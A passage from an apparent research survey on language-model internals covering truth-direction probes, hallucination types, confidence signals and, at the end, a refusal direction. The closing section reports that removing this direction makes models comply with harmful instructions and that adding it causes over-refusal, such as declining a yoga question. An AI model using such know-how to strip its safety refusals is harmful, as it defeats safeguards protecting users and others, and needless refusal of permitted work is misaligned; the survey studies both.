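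*How High Is 0.6? (2026)* suggests that probes may also fail to transfer because they learned the wording of their training statements. It compares Marks and Tegmark's published results with a classifier trained only on the wording of the same statements. After training on "larger than" statements, this classifier got every "smaller than" statement wrong, presumably because the pairs of numbers that make one sentence true make the other false. The probe in the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA-2 did almost as badly, with 7% accuracy, so it may have learned little more than the order of the numbers. In the 70-billion-parameter model, accuracy was 55%. After training on data that included both kinds of comparison, the wording classifier scored 49% on Spanish translations and the probes in both models scored 97%, which is strong evidence that the probes detect more than wording.

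### How a general direction and narrow ones can coexist

A model can have a general truth direction even if a probe trained on one kind of statement fails on another. Let τ be +1 for a true statement and −1 for a false one, and let *g*, *a* and *b* be perpendicular unit vectors. Suppose the model represents the truth of statements about cities as τ(*g* + 3*a*) and the truth of arithmetic statements as τ(*g* + 3*b*), so *g* is a general truth direction and *a* and *b* are narrow ones. Suppose also that the size of the numbers in an arithmetic statement adds *na* to its representation, with *n* spread evenly between −3 and 3.

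A difference of means on the city statements is proportional to *g* + 3*a*. On an arithmetic statement it gives the reading

$$(g+3a)^\top\big(\tau(g+3b)+n\,a\big) = \tau + 3n$$

The second term can be as large as 9, while truth contributes only 1, so this probe would rank a true arithmetic statement above a false one only about 60% of the time. A probe that used *g* alone would output exactly τ on both kinds of statement. The general direction was present, but the city data produced a direction dominated by *a*.

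Training a probe on both city and arithmetic statements can help find *g*, but a probe that works on both does not prove that *g* exists. If the model represented city truth as τ*a* and arithmetic truth as τ*b*, with nothing in common, a probe along *a* + *b* would still recover τ on both, so Ying and colleagues accept that their general probe could be a combination of narrow directions. Testing the probe on a kind of statement absent from the training data is more demanding, because *a* + *b* will not detect truth in those statements if they have their own direction *c*.

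#### Directions that some kinds of truth share

Ying and colleagues first removed their five general directions, then three shared by the definitional, empirical, logical and fictional statements, and then six shared by the definitional, empirical and fictional ones. After that, they extracted the directions specific to one dataset.

In another test, the researchers erased all the information that a linear probe could use to detect one kind of truth, then trained probes for the other kinds. These probes still classified their own kind of statement perfectly, but transferred to only some of the other datasets. A further calculation suggested that more of the truth-related structure is shared by three to six kinds of truth than is common to all of them or specific to one.

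*What Discovering Latent Knowledge Did and Did Not Find* reports that the method of Burns and colleagues, which learns from pairs of opposite answers without labels, also has more than one solution. Many perpendicular probes satisfied its training objective and had high accuracy, so the method alone could not determine which of them corresponded to the model's beliefs.

One direction can also be a poor summary of mixed data even when the activations contain plenty of information about truth. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* used pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "The Sun is a star" and "The Sun is a planet", and took the main axis along which the paired activations differ. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, this axis had an AUROC of 0.792 on pairs from CounterFact, a collection of facts about named people, places and things. When the data also included questions about popular misconceptions,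 its AUROC fell to 0.638. The AUROC of a linear probe trained with labels on the full activations fell only from 0.854 to 0.841.

#### Training on several datasets at once

In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to classify answers supplied to a model as correct or incorrect, then tested them on datasets not used in training. They trained some probes on TruthfulQA alone, a set of questions that invite popular misconceptions, and others on three datasets together, excluding the test dataset. The table gives the average AUROC on science questions, common-sense questions and factual claims for six of their eight models.

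| Model | Trained on TruthfulQA | Trained on three datasets |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Large (774 million) | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 0.53 | 0.85 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 0.65 | 0.80 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.39 | 0.81 |
| Qwen2-7B | 0.66 | 0.91 |

The GPT-2 models gained little. They were also the only base models in the comparison, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of size from that of post-training.

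A sum of unrelated directions from the training data would not explain the gains in the other models, because the test dataset was new to the probe. But the comparison gives joint training an advantage, because it always included two of the three ordinary datasets, which may resemble the held-out one more than TruthfulQA does. A probe trained only on science questions might also work well on common-sense questions. If so, the gain would come from including a similar dataset and would not require a direction common to all the datasets.

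Cho and colleagues left a fifth dataset, HaluEval, out of these averages because its format is very different. Probes trained on TruthfulQA scored between 0.18 and 0.47 on it, below chance, although probes trained on HaluEval reached 0.99. The directions from the two datasets had an absolute cosine of only 0.08. Unrelated directions should give a transfer score of about 0.5, so a score as low as 0.18 means that the two directions tended to give opposite results on HaluEval, which an unweighted cosine can hide.

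These results are evidence that models with at least a billion parameters have broad truth directions, but a broad direction that helps detection may have little effect on what a model writes. When Ying and colleagues steered a model along the general direction, its preference for right answers weakened slightly. They suggest that this direction mixes factual truth with sycophancy, since steering along the narrow sycophancy direction did more harm.

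### Recall of the wrong fact

A probe that transfers well between factual questions may be detecting whether the model recalled something about the subject, rather than whether its answer is true. George Eliot lived in London but was born near Nuneaton. A model asked for her birthplace might answer "London" because it strongly associates her with the city. If asked who wrote *The Salt Ledgers of Quellmouth*, it might make up a name without recalling anything about the book. Both answers are wrong, but the first involves recall, as a correct answer would.

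Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, divided false answers by whether they relied on what the model had learned about the subject. They gave Llama-3-8B and Mistral-7B 12,293 sentences to complete, made from facts in Wikidata, such as "Barack Obama was born in the city of". They then blocked attention from later tokens to the subject's name and measured how much the model's output probabilities changed. They took a false answer to rely on this knowledge if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, and called it an associated hallucination. They called the rest unassociated hallucinations.

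Llama produced 3,506 correct answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones. The associated hallucinations were mostly about well-known subjects, with popularity measured by Wikipedia page views. They made up 14% of all answers about the most popular group of subjects and 1% of those about the least popular group.

Inside the model, associated hallucinations resembled correct answers at each of the three stages examined:

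1. The early layers build up information at the subject's name. The activations there were about as long for associated hallucinations as for correct answers, but up to 5% shorter for unassociated ones.
2. The middle layers copy this information to the end of the sentence through attention. The amount copied was large for correct answers and associated hallucinations, and smaller for unassociated ones.
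3. The later layers turn the result into an answer. By layer 25, the average cosine between final-token activations was about 0.2 among correct answers, 0.2 among associated hallucinations and 0.5 among unassociated ones. The researchers explain that strong information about a particular subject moves each activation in its own way, while activations without it stay close together.

Cheang and colleagues selected associated hallucinations for their dependence on attention to the subject, which partly explains the similarity at the second stage. They acknowledge this and offer the other two stages as independent support. However, the final activation is not fully independent, because it depends on what attention copied there. The length of the activations at the subject's name is better evidence, because the model computes those activations without the attention that the test blocked.

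Probes and simpler measures then had to separate each kind of false answer from correct ones. The table shows AUROC.

| Information used | Llama, associated | Llama, unassociated | Mistral, associated | Mistral, unassociated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Activation at the subject | 0.65 | 0.91 | 0.57 | 0.81 |
| Attention to the subject | 0.58 | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.87 |
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 | 0.63 | 0.92 |
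| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 | 0.52 | 0.84 |

The best probe detected unassociated hallucinations in Llama with an AUROC of 0.93, but counting views of the subject's Wikipedia page gave 0.87 without using the model. Much of the probes' success could come from detecting whether a subject is familiar. Only 16% of Llama's false answers were associated hallucinations, so a probe that misses most of them can still look accurate on a random mixture of errors.

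Two other studies describe a similar split between familiarity and accuracy. *Does Bielik Know What It Doesn't Know? (2026)* finds that a family of Polish models recognises names well before it has reliable facts about them. *Graded Entity-Familiarity Readouts in Language Models (2026)* interprets the internal signal it measures as familiarity rather than truth.

The last-token probes retained some ability to detect associated hallucinations, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.63. In other experiments, adding activations to simpler measures gave at most a small improvement in predicting correctness. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models (2026)* reports that activations improved predictions by only 2.4 percentage points over the best baseline that used the prompt, which was within the variation between test runs. *Detecting Errors in Large Language Model Responses (2026)*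 found that adding activations to output-based measures raised the AUROC on multiple-choice questions by 0.03 for a Qwen model and 0.06 for a Llama model.

### Whether recall explains the truth direction

Recall of the subject cannot fully explain how probes separate true statements from false ones. "George Eliot wrote *Middlemarch*" and "George Eliot wrote *Dracula*" have the same subject, so a signal that she is familiar would be present in both. To tell them apart, the model has to compare what it recalls with what the statement claims. *The Anatomy of a Truth Direction* shows this especially clearly because its paired sentences share a subject and it reads the activations at the full stop that ends both.

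The comparison still depends on whether the model knows the facts. On 45 pairs of common facts that Qwen2.5-1.5B could reproduce, the main axis separated true and false statements with an AUROC of 0.938, compared with 0.792 on the CounterFact pairs. The model correctly completed only 32% of a sample of 200 CounterFact prompts. The two sets also differ in subject matter, so comparing known and unknown facts within CounterFact would have been a better test of the effect of knowledge.

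Results across models only partly support this explanation. In the base versions of Qwen2.5 with 0.5, 1.5 and 3 billion parameters, the share of facts completed correctly rose from 28% to 32% to 38%, and the AUROC rose from 0.705 to 0.792 to 0.831. But post-trained Gemma 2 2B completed slightly fewer facts correctly than its base version (34% vs. 36%) and had a much higher AUROC (0.876 vs. 0.777). Something other than the amount of knowledge must also affect how well the axis works.

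Whether a truth direction tracks truth or recall, it should separate true from false statements better on known facts, because a model without information about where someone was born contains nothing that could distinguish the true birthplace from a false one. False statements that the model's own associations favour would be a better test. If the direction tracks recall, it should classify "George Eliot was born in London" as true in a model that wrongly associates her birth with London. If it classified the statement as false, the activations would contain information that corrects the association.

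Cho and colleagues' results on TruthfulQA come close to such a test. Their probes separated correct answers from common misconceptions with AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 across 11 models. When the researchers asked four of the models whether an answer was true, the probability of "true" gave AUROCs of only 0.44 to 0.64. If the activations reflected only how strong an association was, the probes should have had trouble distinguishing a popular misconception from the correct answer.

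However, these probes transfer weakly to other datasets, so they may detect something specific to TruthfulQA. For example, its correct answers might be more cautious in tone. Cho and colleagues showed that answer length alone gave only 0.54 and that their probe still worked on paraphrased answers, but a paraphrase can keep a cautious tone. The result is therefore suggestive evidence against the recall explanation, and it would be stronger if the same probe also detected associated hallucinations about people and places.

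### Teaching a model to refuse false answers

The difference between the two kinds of false answer also affects whether training can teach a model to admit ignorance. Cheang and colleagues trained Llama-3-8B to decline 1,000 questions that it had answered with unassociated hallucinations, and to keep its original answers to 1,000 questions it had got right. On 200 new questions of each type, the model declined 82% of those that had led to unassociated hallucinations but only 28% of those that had led to associated ones.

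The model also declined 29.5% of the questions it had previously answered correctly, a slightly higher rate than for associated hallucinations. So on questions like the one about George Eliot's birthplace, its new tendency to refuse did not distinguish wrong answers from right ones.

After the same training on 1,000 associated hallucinations, the model declined only 33% of new questions that had led to associated hallucinations and 23.5% of those that had led to unassociated ones. Cheang and colleagues attribute this to the activations for associated hallucinations, which vary widely and overlap with those for correct answers. There may be no common pattern for the training to connect with refusal.

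These results fit the default refusal that Lindsey and colleagues described in Claude 3.5 Haiku. Training can strengthen that default where recognition is weak, but a famous novelist's name suppresses it even when the model recalls the wrong town.

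## Confidence: output probability, expected correctness and what the model says

A model that wrongly gives London as George Eliot's birthplace might give "London" a 90% probability, contain internal signs that the answer is wrong, and reply "95%" when a user asks how sure it is. Researchers call all three quantities "confidence", but they measure each differently.

One measure of output confidence, the concentration of the model's probability on the tokens it produces, is the probability of the answer itself. Another is the entropy of the probabilities for the next token,

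$$H = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$$

which is zero when one token has all the probability and rises as the probability spreads out. Because both measures also depend on how many wordings an answer has, researchers sometimes sample several answers and count how many agree in meaning.

Expected correctness is an internal estimate of how likely the model's answer is to be right. Researchers look for such an estimate by grading the model's answers to many questions and training a probe to predict from the model's activations whether each answer is correct.

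Stated confidence is the easiest to collect, because researchers only have to ask the model for a number or a phrase such as "almost certain".

*Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (Cacioli, 2026) reports all three measurements for the post-trained version of Gemma 3 4B on the same 1,000 trivia questions. The model stated near-maximum confidence in 97.7% of its answers, so its stated confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of only 0.554. The entropy of the first token had an AUROC of 0.701. Probes ranged from 0.619 to 0.837, depending on the layer and token position, but they had the advantage of being trained on 2,000 other questions with marked answers.

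AUROC measures only whether right answers tend to get higher confidence than wrong ones. Calibration requires, for example, that 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are right. A model that answers 60% of questions correctly and states 60% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its AUROC is 0.5. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, 2026) reports a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. On 842 questions, the average gap between confidence and accuracy was 0.037 for stated confidence and 0.070 for agreement among ten sampled answers. But agreement was about twice as good at separating right answers from wrong ones, because the calibrated values of stated confidence clustered near the average success rate.

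### Neurons that change output confidence but not the answer

A model turns its final token scores, the logits *z*, into probabilities with this formula:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 4, 2 and 0 give probabilities of 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Halving the logits to 2, 1 and 0 changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The order stays the same, so a model that always picks the most probable token would write the same text, but the entropy nearly doubles, from 0.44 to 0.83.

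Stolfo, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Confidence Regulation Neurons in Language Models*, explain how some neurons in the last MLP make this kind of change. A neuron is one of the MLP's key-value pairs. These "entropy neurons" work in four steps:

1. The neuron has large weights, so it adds a long vector to the residual stream when it is active.
2. That vector lies almost entirely along directions to which the model's final matrix, which turns the activation into logits, barely responds. The direct effect on the logits is therefore close to zero.
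3. Before applying the matrix, the model rescales the activation by layer normalisation. This subtracts the mean of the activation's numbers and divides by their standard deviation:

$$\mathrm{LN}(x) = \frac{x - m(x)}{\sqrt{\mathrm{Var}(x) + \epsilon}}$$

4. The long vector raises the standard deviation, so the division shrinks everything else in the activation. All the logits shrink by about the same factor, and the probabilities become more even.

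Suppose the part of the activation that determines the logits has length 10, and the neuron adds a perpendicular vector of length 17.3. The total length is then $\sqrt{100 + 300} = 20$. The model divides the activation by twice as much as before, so logits of 4, 2 and 0 become 2, 1 and 0.

Entropy neurons' large weights were an early clue that they matter, since training penalises large weights unless they improve predictions. In GPT-2 Small, Stolfo and colleagues found that about a dozen of the residual stream's 768 dimensions have almost no effect on the logits, and that entropy neurons write almost exclusively to those dimensions. They then fixed each neuron at its average activation and measured the change in prediction quality, with and without holding the layer normalisation divisor constant. Holding it constant made no significant difference for 100 randomly chosen neurons, but for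 six entropy neurons it removed a substantial part of the effect, and in some cases most of it. They also found entropy neurons in other models of up to seven billion parameters, including Gemma 2B and LLaMA-2-7B. Du and colleagues later compared entropy neurons in base and post-trained models.

Lowering a model's confidence can reduce its training penalty, which is −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. In the example, halving the logits raises the penalty from 0.14 to 0.41 if the first token comes next, but lowers it from 4.14 to 2.41 if the third does. If those were the only two possibilities, halving the logits would reduce the average penalty as long as the third token came next more than about 13% of the time.

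On ordinary text, one entropy neuron in GPT-2 Small reduced the penalty for a confident but wrong prediction of "otherapy" after the fragment "Mes". Stolfo and colleagues also gave the model the same 100 tokens of text twice in a row, which makes it very confident in the second copy. When they capped the neuron at its average activation from the first copy, entropy in the second copy fell by up to 70%, so the neuron had been keeping the model from becoming even more confident.

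The paper reports a second group of neurons that raise or lower each token's logit according to how common the token is in the training text. These neurons also affect confidence, but because they act on the logits directly, they can change which token is most likely.

Both mechanisms apply to whatever token comes next, including word fragments and repeated text. They show that a model can adjust its output confidence separately from its choice of token, but they don't show that this adjustment depends on whether the model knows a fact.

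### Predicting success from the question alone

An estimate of correctness could exist before the model has written any answer. *No Answer Needed* looks for one in six open models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The researchers took the activation *h* at the last token of each question, let the model answer, and computed the difference of means *w* between questions it got right and questions it got wrong. A new question's score is its position along that direction, measured from the midpoint μ of the two averages:

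$$\text{score}(h) = \frac{(h-\mu)^\top w}{\lVert w \rVert}$$

They computed *w* from trivia questions and tested it on other kinds of questions. They compared it with the model's stated confidence and with a classifier trained on the same trivia questions. The classifier used only numerical representations of the question text from a separate OpenAI model. The table gives AUROCs for two of the post-trained models.

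| Model and measure | Trivia | Birth years | Cities | Olympic medals | Simple sums | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B, internal direction | 0.83 | 0.71 | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.50 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, text classifier | 0.76 | 0.58 | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.45 | 0.57 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, stated confidence | 0.58 | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 0.91 | 0.60 |
| Mistral-7B, internal direction | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.88 | 0.65 | 0.78 | 0.58 |
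| Mistral-7B, text classifier | 0.85 | 0.67 | 0.71 | 0.64 | 0.49 | 0.56 |
| Mistral-7B, stated confidence | 0.57 | 0.63 | 0.71 | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.53 |

On new trivia questions, the text classifier did better than the internal direction in five of the six models. This means much of what makes a trivia question hard is apparent from its text. The evidence for an internal signal comes from the other datasets, where the classifier usually did much worse. Part of that difference may arise because the classifier used logistic regression, which can fit details of the trivia questions more closely than a difference of means does. Stated confidence was mostly a poor predictor, but it beat the internal direction on simple sums in Llama-3.3-70B.

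Ghosh and colleagues also compared question-only probes with a classifier that only counted the question's words. The probes predicted whether ten sampled answers would disagree, which measures output confidence rather than correctness. On factual questions, the probes usually passed an AUROC of 0.65 in the first or second layer, but the word-count classifier did at least as well as the probe at that layer in nine of eleven combinations of model and dataset. At the best layer, the probes averaged 0.88, compared with 0.81 for the word counts. Choosing the best of 21 layers favours the probes, but the gap suggests that later layers add information beyond the word counts.

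#### Replies of "I don't know"

Some models in *No Answer Needed* replied "I don't know" even though the prompt urged them to answer. Their activations on those questions were further towards the "wrong" end of the direction than their activations on questions they answered incorrectly. The researchers conclude that the direction could also be interpreted as a measure of confidence, with the model declining to answer only when the score is very low.

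That result follows partly from the method, because the researchers counted "I don't know" as a wrong answer when they computed the direction. Any feature typical of those replies, such as an early tendency to decline, would have shifted the direction towards that feature. Computing the direction only from questions that the model tried to answer would remove this problem. The result is also a correlation, since the researchers did not test whether steering along the direction makes the model decline more often.

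Another possibility is that the score reflects how familiar a name is, rather than whether the model recalled the right year. When Mistral-7B had to give birth years, its highest-scoring right answers were for Charles Darwin and Albert Einstein, and one of its highest-scoring wrong answers was for another well-known name, A. A. Milne, whose birth it placed ten years too late.

### When a model forms its stated confidence

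A model might work out its stated confidence only when asked, by going back over the question and answer. Or it might assess the answer as it finishes it, store that assessment, and retrieve it later. *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) tests these two accounts mainly in Gemma 3 27B, and repeats many of the tests in Qwen 2.5 7B and Magistral Small, a 24-billion-parameter reasoning model.

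The prompt contained a trivia question, the model's answer, a line break, instructions for rating the answer, and a colon, after which the model gave its rating. Information in a transformer flows only from earlier tokens to later ones, so at the line break the model has the complete answer but no information that a request for a rating will follow. If the activation there already controls the rating, the model must have assessed its answer without being asked.

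Four interventions support the second account:

- Steering: the researchers took the difference between activations on high-confidence and low-confidence answers. Adding it at the line break raised the rating, most strongly in layers 21 to 25, and the opposite direction lowered it. Steering at the final colon worked best later, in layers 30 to 35. Steering had no effect at the token just after the line break.
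- Patching: replacing the embeddings of the answer with averages reduced confident ratings to the lowest level. Restoring the original activation at the line break brought back part of the rating.
- Swapping: when the researchers gave a confidently rated answer the line-break activation from a doubtful one, the rating fell. Swaps between two answers with similar ratings had much less effect, so the activation carries more than the content of the answer.
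- Blocking attention: with a short prompt, preventing the final colon from attending to the question and answer had no more effect than a control. Preventing it from attending to the line break changed about 21% of ratings, compared with about 10% in the control.

The order of the layers also fits storage after the answer, since information moves from the answer to the line break in layers 22 to 28 and from the line break to the colon in layers 30 to 36. However, blocking the link between the colon and the line break had no effect with the original, longer prompt. Kumaran and colleagues suggest that the information can also travel through the more than 100 tokens of instructions in between. They regard storage after the answer as the main route in these settings but do not rule out others.

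The model stores more than its output confidence. Six measures based on the probabilities of the answer's tokens together explained 10% of the variation in stated confidence, while a probe on the line-break activation explained 38%. Steering just before the answer began, where the model chooses its first token, had no effect on stated confidence.

Stated confidence separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.71, slightly below the 0.75 for the average log-probability of the answer's tokens. Some of the extra information in stated confidence may therefore have little to do with whether the answer is right.

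### How stated confidence relates to accuracy

*Closing the Confidence-Faithfulness Gap in Large Language Models* (Miao and Ungar, 2026) compares expected correctness with stated confidence in base and post-trained versions of Llama-3.1-8B, Qwen2.5-7B and Mistral-7B. Its detailed geometric results are for the base version of Qwen2.5-7B. Miao and Ungar measured that model's accuracy on each question as the share of 50 attempts it got right. One probe predicted this share from activations on a prompt that asked only for a solution. Another predicted stated confidence from activations on a prompt that asked only for a confidence rating.

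On new questions, one probe explained 55% of the variance in accuracy and the other explained 85% of the variance in stated confidence. The cosine similarity between the two probes' weights was below 0.04 at every layer. Miao and Ungar conclude that the model has the information needed to rate itself well but does not use it when it states its confidence.

The two sets of activations came from different prompts, which weakens the evidence from the low cosine. Poulis and colleagues found that adding a question to the prompt can make a truth direction almost perpendicular to the original one, even though both concern the truth of the same statements. Miao and Ungar partly address this problem in a further analysis that uses matched activations. They found ten directions that predicted accuracy and ten that predicted stated confidence, then removed one set and tested how well they could still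 predict the other quantity. The probe for stated confidence kept 96% to 99% of its R² after they removed the accuracy directions, and the probe for accuracy kept 72% to 96% after they removed the confidence directions.

The two sets of directions still shared some information. In most layers, the strongest correlation between a combination of readings from one set and a combination from the other was between 0.23 and 0.36. The highest was 0.40, in layer 6.

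#### Asking for the answer and the rating together

Miao and Ungar also computed two difference-of-means directions, one between questions with high and low stated confidence and one between questions with high and low accuracy. When the prompt asked only for a rating, the cosine similarity between the directions rose to 0.26 at layer 21. When it asked for both a rating and a solution, the similarity was negative at every layer and reached −0.63 at layer 15.

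These figures are for different vectors than the probe weights, whose cosine with each other was below 0.04, so they do not show that two perpendicular directions became opposed. The value of 0.26 is far above the chance level of about 0.017 for random directions in this model. With a rating-only prompt, the two properties therefore look almost unrelated by one method and weakly aligned by the other.

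The negative cosine means the average difference between confidently and doubtfully rated questions pointed partly the opposite way from the difference between easy and hard ones. Miao and Ungar call this the "reasoning contamination effect" and suggest that the model mistakes signs of effort for signs of competence. But their prompt told the model to give the rating before solving the problem, and they took the activations at the end of the prompt, before the model had done either. The change must therefore come from the instructions, or from processing they trigger, rather than from written reasoning.

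A confound could also produce the negative value. For example, the joint prompt might make the model rate long problems more highly, even though it is less accurate on them. Problem length would then contribute to both directions with opposite signs. If length's contribution were *c* times as strong as each property's, and the properties were otherwise perpendicular, the cosine would be $-c^2/(1+c^2)$, which is −0.63 for *c* = 1.3.

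Steering Mistral-7B along the direction for stated confidence changed its average stated confidence on mathematics problems from 65% to 23% (strong negative steering) or 99% (strong positive steering). The direction comes from 11 versions of a prompt telling the model to be more or less cautious. Comparing versions of the same question controls for its difficulty but not for the instruction, so the direction may partly represent following an instruction to sound sure.

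Miao and Ungar used the probe for accuracy to choose how strongly to steer the confidence rating on each question. This reduced the average gap between stated confidence and accuracy from 14.9 to 3.7 percentage points in Llama and from 35.1 to 3.3 in Mistral. The model solved the problems in a separate run without steering, so steering could not affect its answers. When the model solved a problem and rated its confidence in the same run, steering confidence more strongly also reduced accuracy. Stated confidence and accuracy therefore fail the test of independent control in that setting.

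### Confidence as readiness to commit

Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, proposes that stated confidence mainly reflects whether a model will commit to its answer. A model answered a question, then separately rated its confidence. Later it was given its answer again and had to commit to it or abstain. If it abstained, a fictitious user would get "I don't know". The prompt for the rating did not mention this later choice.

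For each measure of confidence, Kumaran calculated how much better it predicted the later choice than it predicted correctness:

$$\Delta = \text{AUROC}_{\text{abstention}} - \text{AUROC}_{\text{correctness}}$$

Four models without extended reasoning, including GPT-4o and Gemma 4 31B, answered two sets of questions. When they rated their confidence in words, the difference was between 0.05 and 0.26 in all eight combinations of model and dataset. For the calibrated probability of the chosen option, the difference was near zero or negative in seven of the eight. Four reasoning models showed the same pattern for stated confidence in 15 of 16 combinations.

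The difference can be positive even if stated confidence contains only an estimate of correctness. Suppose a model commits to an answer whenever it estimates that the answer has more than a 60% chance of being right. That estimate perfectly predicts whether the model commits, even if it is a poor predictor of which answers are right.

To distinguish between these explanations, Kumaran used a linear fit to remove the part of stated confidence that the calibrated option probability could predict. The remainder still predicted abstention, with a median AUROC of 0.64, but predicted correctness no better than guessing, with a median of 0.49. If stated confidence and option probability were both noisy measures of one estimate of correctness, the remainder should have contained some of that estimate and predicted correctness slightly. The result therefore supports a second component that is related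 to the decision to abstain but not to correctness.

#### The decision inside Gemma

Kumaran then trained probes on the activation just after the answer, before the model had seen the request to commit or abstain.

| | Gemma 4 31B | Gemma 3 27B |
|---|---|---|
| AUROC for the later decision | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| AUROC for correctness | 0.66 | 0.64 |
| Cosine between these two probes | −0.01 | −0.025 |
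| Cosine between directions for stated confidence and option probability | 0.35 to 0.48 | about 0.80 |

In Gemma 4, the activation at the end of the question predicted the decision to abstain with an AUROC of only 0.68, so most of the signal appears after the model has an answer to assess. The decision probe's scores also formed two groups, one of which was about as large as the set of answers from which the model later abstained.

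Some difference between the probes is expected. The model computes the later decision itself, so its activations can contain nearly everything that determines that decision, but correctness depends on facts the model may not have. The probes could therefore score 0.94 for the decision and 0.66 for correctness even if the model based its decision on its best available estimate of correctness.

The cosine of −0.01 needs similar caution, because a probe that predicts correctness only moderately well may have noisy weights, which would move the cosine closer to zero.

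The steering test provides more direct evidence. In Gemma 4, Kumaran computed one direction from answers with high and low stated confidence and another from answers with high and low option probability. The two overlapped, so he removed from each the part that lay along the other. He then added what was left of each, scaled to 12% of the activation's length, at the point where the model chose between committing to an answer and abstaining, and measured the effect on 200 new questions.

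Steering towards low stated confidence made the model abstain more often. Steering towards high stated confidence reduced abstention slightly, perhaps because the model already abstained on only about 15% of answers. Steering along the direction specific to option probability also changed how often the model abstained. Each kind of confidence can therefore influence the decision to abstain through activity it does not share with the other. Kumaran did not attempt this test in Gemma 3, where the two directions were too similar to separate reliably.

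*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (2026) reports compatible results. In all four models tested, option probability and stated confidence each helped predict abstention independently of the other. Steering confidence changed how often a model abstained. About 67% of that effect came through changes in confidence, and 26% through changes in how the model turned confidence into a decision.

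#### Committing to an answer while reasoning

When a reasoning model reaches a possible answer, it must similarly either stop or keep checking. *On the Interplay between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models* (Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues, 2026) studied three open models with 32 billion parameters. About 87% of the models' reasoning traces contained only one distinct answer, yet the models proposed an answer about eight times on average before stopping.

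After these proposals, the researchers asked for a rating from 0 to 9 and computed a direction from high and low ratings. They computed a second direction, which should represent commitment, from final and earlier proposals. They steered the model with each direction and measured the probability that the next word would be one, such as "Wait" or "But", that signals a change of course.

Steering along the confidence direction changed this probability about as much as steering along the commitment direction. The difference between positive and negative steering was 0.59 to 0.74 for confidence and 0.56 to 0.81 for commitment, depending on the model. But only the confidence direction had much effect on ratings, shifting them by 4.3 to 6.1 points between positive and negative steering, compared with 0.6 to 1.2 for the commitment direction.

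This supports a link from stated confidence to commitment, but makes it less likely that the two are the same feature. The ratings were also only weakly correlated (0.15) with actual decisions to commit. The asymmetry might arise partly because the commitment direction includes other differences between early and final proposals, such as how much text came before them. Steering along that direction could then make a model stop without making it rate its answer more highly.

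### One quantity or several

Low correlations between measures of confidence are poor evidence that the measures reflect separate features, because an unreliable measure correlates weakly with everything. Ghosh and colleagues asked models to express their confidence in three ways: as a number from 0 to 100, as one of five labels, and as a choice between answering and passing under a scoring rule. The numbers had a correlation of only 0.13 with the labels and −0.07 with the choices. Nearly nine in ten of the numbers were 90 or higher, yet the models passed on 27% of those questions.

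If two measures of one quantity have independent errors, their correlation cannot be expected to exceed

$$\sqrt{r_1 r_2}$$

where *r* is how well each measure correlates with an equivalent version of itself. With *r*₁ = 0.13 for stated confidence and a perfect second measure, the limit is about 0.36. Ghosh and colleagues found a correlation of 0.09 between stated confidence and the other signals. That is below the limit, but much of its distance from 1 could come from unreliable ratings in these small models.

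Kumaran's analysis is better evidence for more than one quantity, since noise alone would not explain why the remainder of stated confidence predicts abstention but not correctness. Another argument comes from the entropy neurons, which are in the last layer, so no later attention step uses their output. If a researcher switches them off while the model answers a question, and the model still writes the same tokens, its output confidence in the answer changes, but the activations from which it later forms its stated confidence stay the same. At least this part of output confidence can therefore vary without affecting stated confidence.

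The quantities also partly overlap. In Gemma 3 27B, the directions for stated confidence and option probability had a cosine of about 0.80, and in Gemma 4 31B, steering along either of the separated directions affected abstention. *The Value Axis* (2026) suggests that representations of confidence could be part of a more general direction for whether the model is on the right track. Such a direction could explain some of the overlap, though each measure could still have its own components.

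Training can also make a model's stated confidence a better predictor of whether its answers are correct. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 trivia questions and trained Gemma 3 4B to state a confidence that matched the fraction that were correct. A first attempt failed because it used only questions on which the most common answer was right, so nearly all the training examples called for high confidence. With all the questions included, the AUROC of stated confidence on new questions rose from 0.554 to 0.774, above the 0.701 for the original model's first-token entropy. Training on shuffled ratings gave 0.501. The improved ratings were almost all 5% or 95%, and the model's accuracy on trivia questions fell by 7.5 percentage points.

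## Refusal of harmful requests and the recognition of harm

A model may know a lot about George Eliot's handwriting and still decline to help a user forge one of her letters. This is a safety refusal. Models sometimes refuse to answer harmless questions that resemble harmful ones, such as how Eliot kills off Mr Casaubon in *Middlemarch*. Researchers call this over-refusal.

Arditi, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction*, studied safety refusals in 13 open chat models with 1.8 to 72 billion parameters. For each model, they computed the difference between its mean activations on harmful instructions, which it usually refused, and on harmless ones, which it usually answered. They took these activations from the fixed tokens that separate the user's message from the model's reply.

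Adding the direction made models refuse harmless instructions. Gemma 7B, for example, declined to list the health benefits of yoga on the grounds that yoga could be dangerous. Removing the direction made models refuse far fewer harmful instructions. Adding the direction is therefore enough to produce refusal, and normal refusals depend on it. The researchers had picked each model's direction from many candidates for its strong effect on refusal, but the effect held on new instructions.

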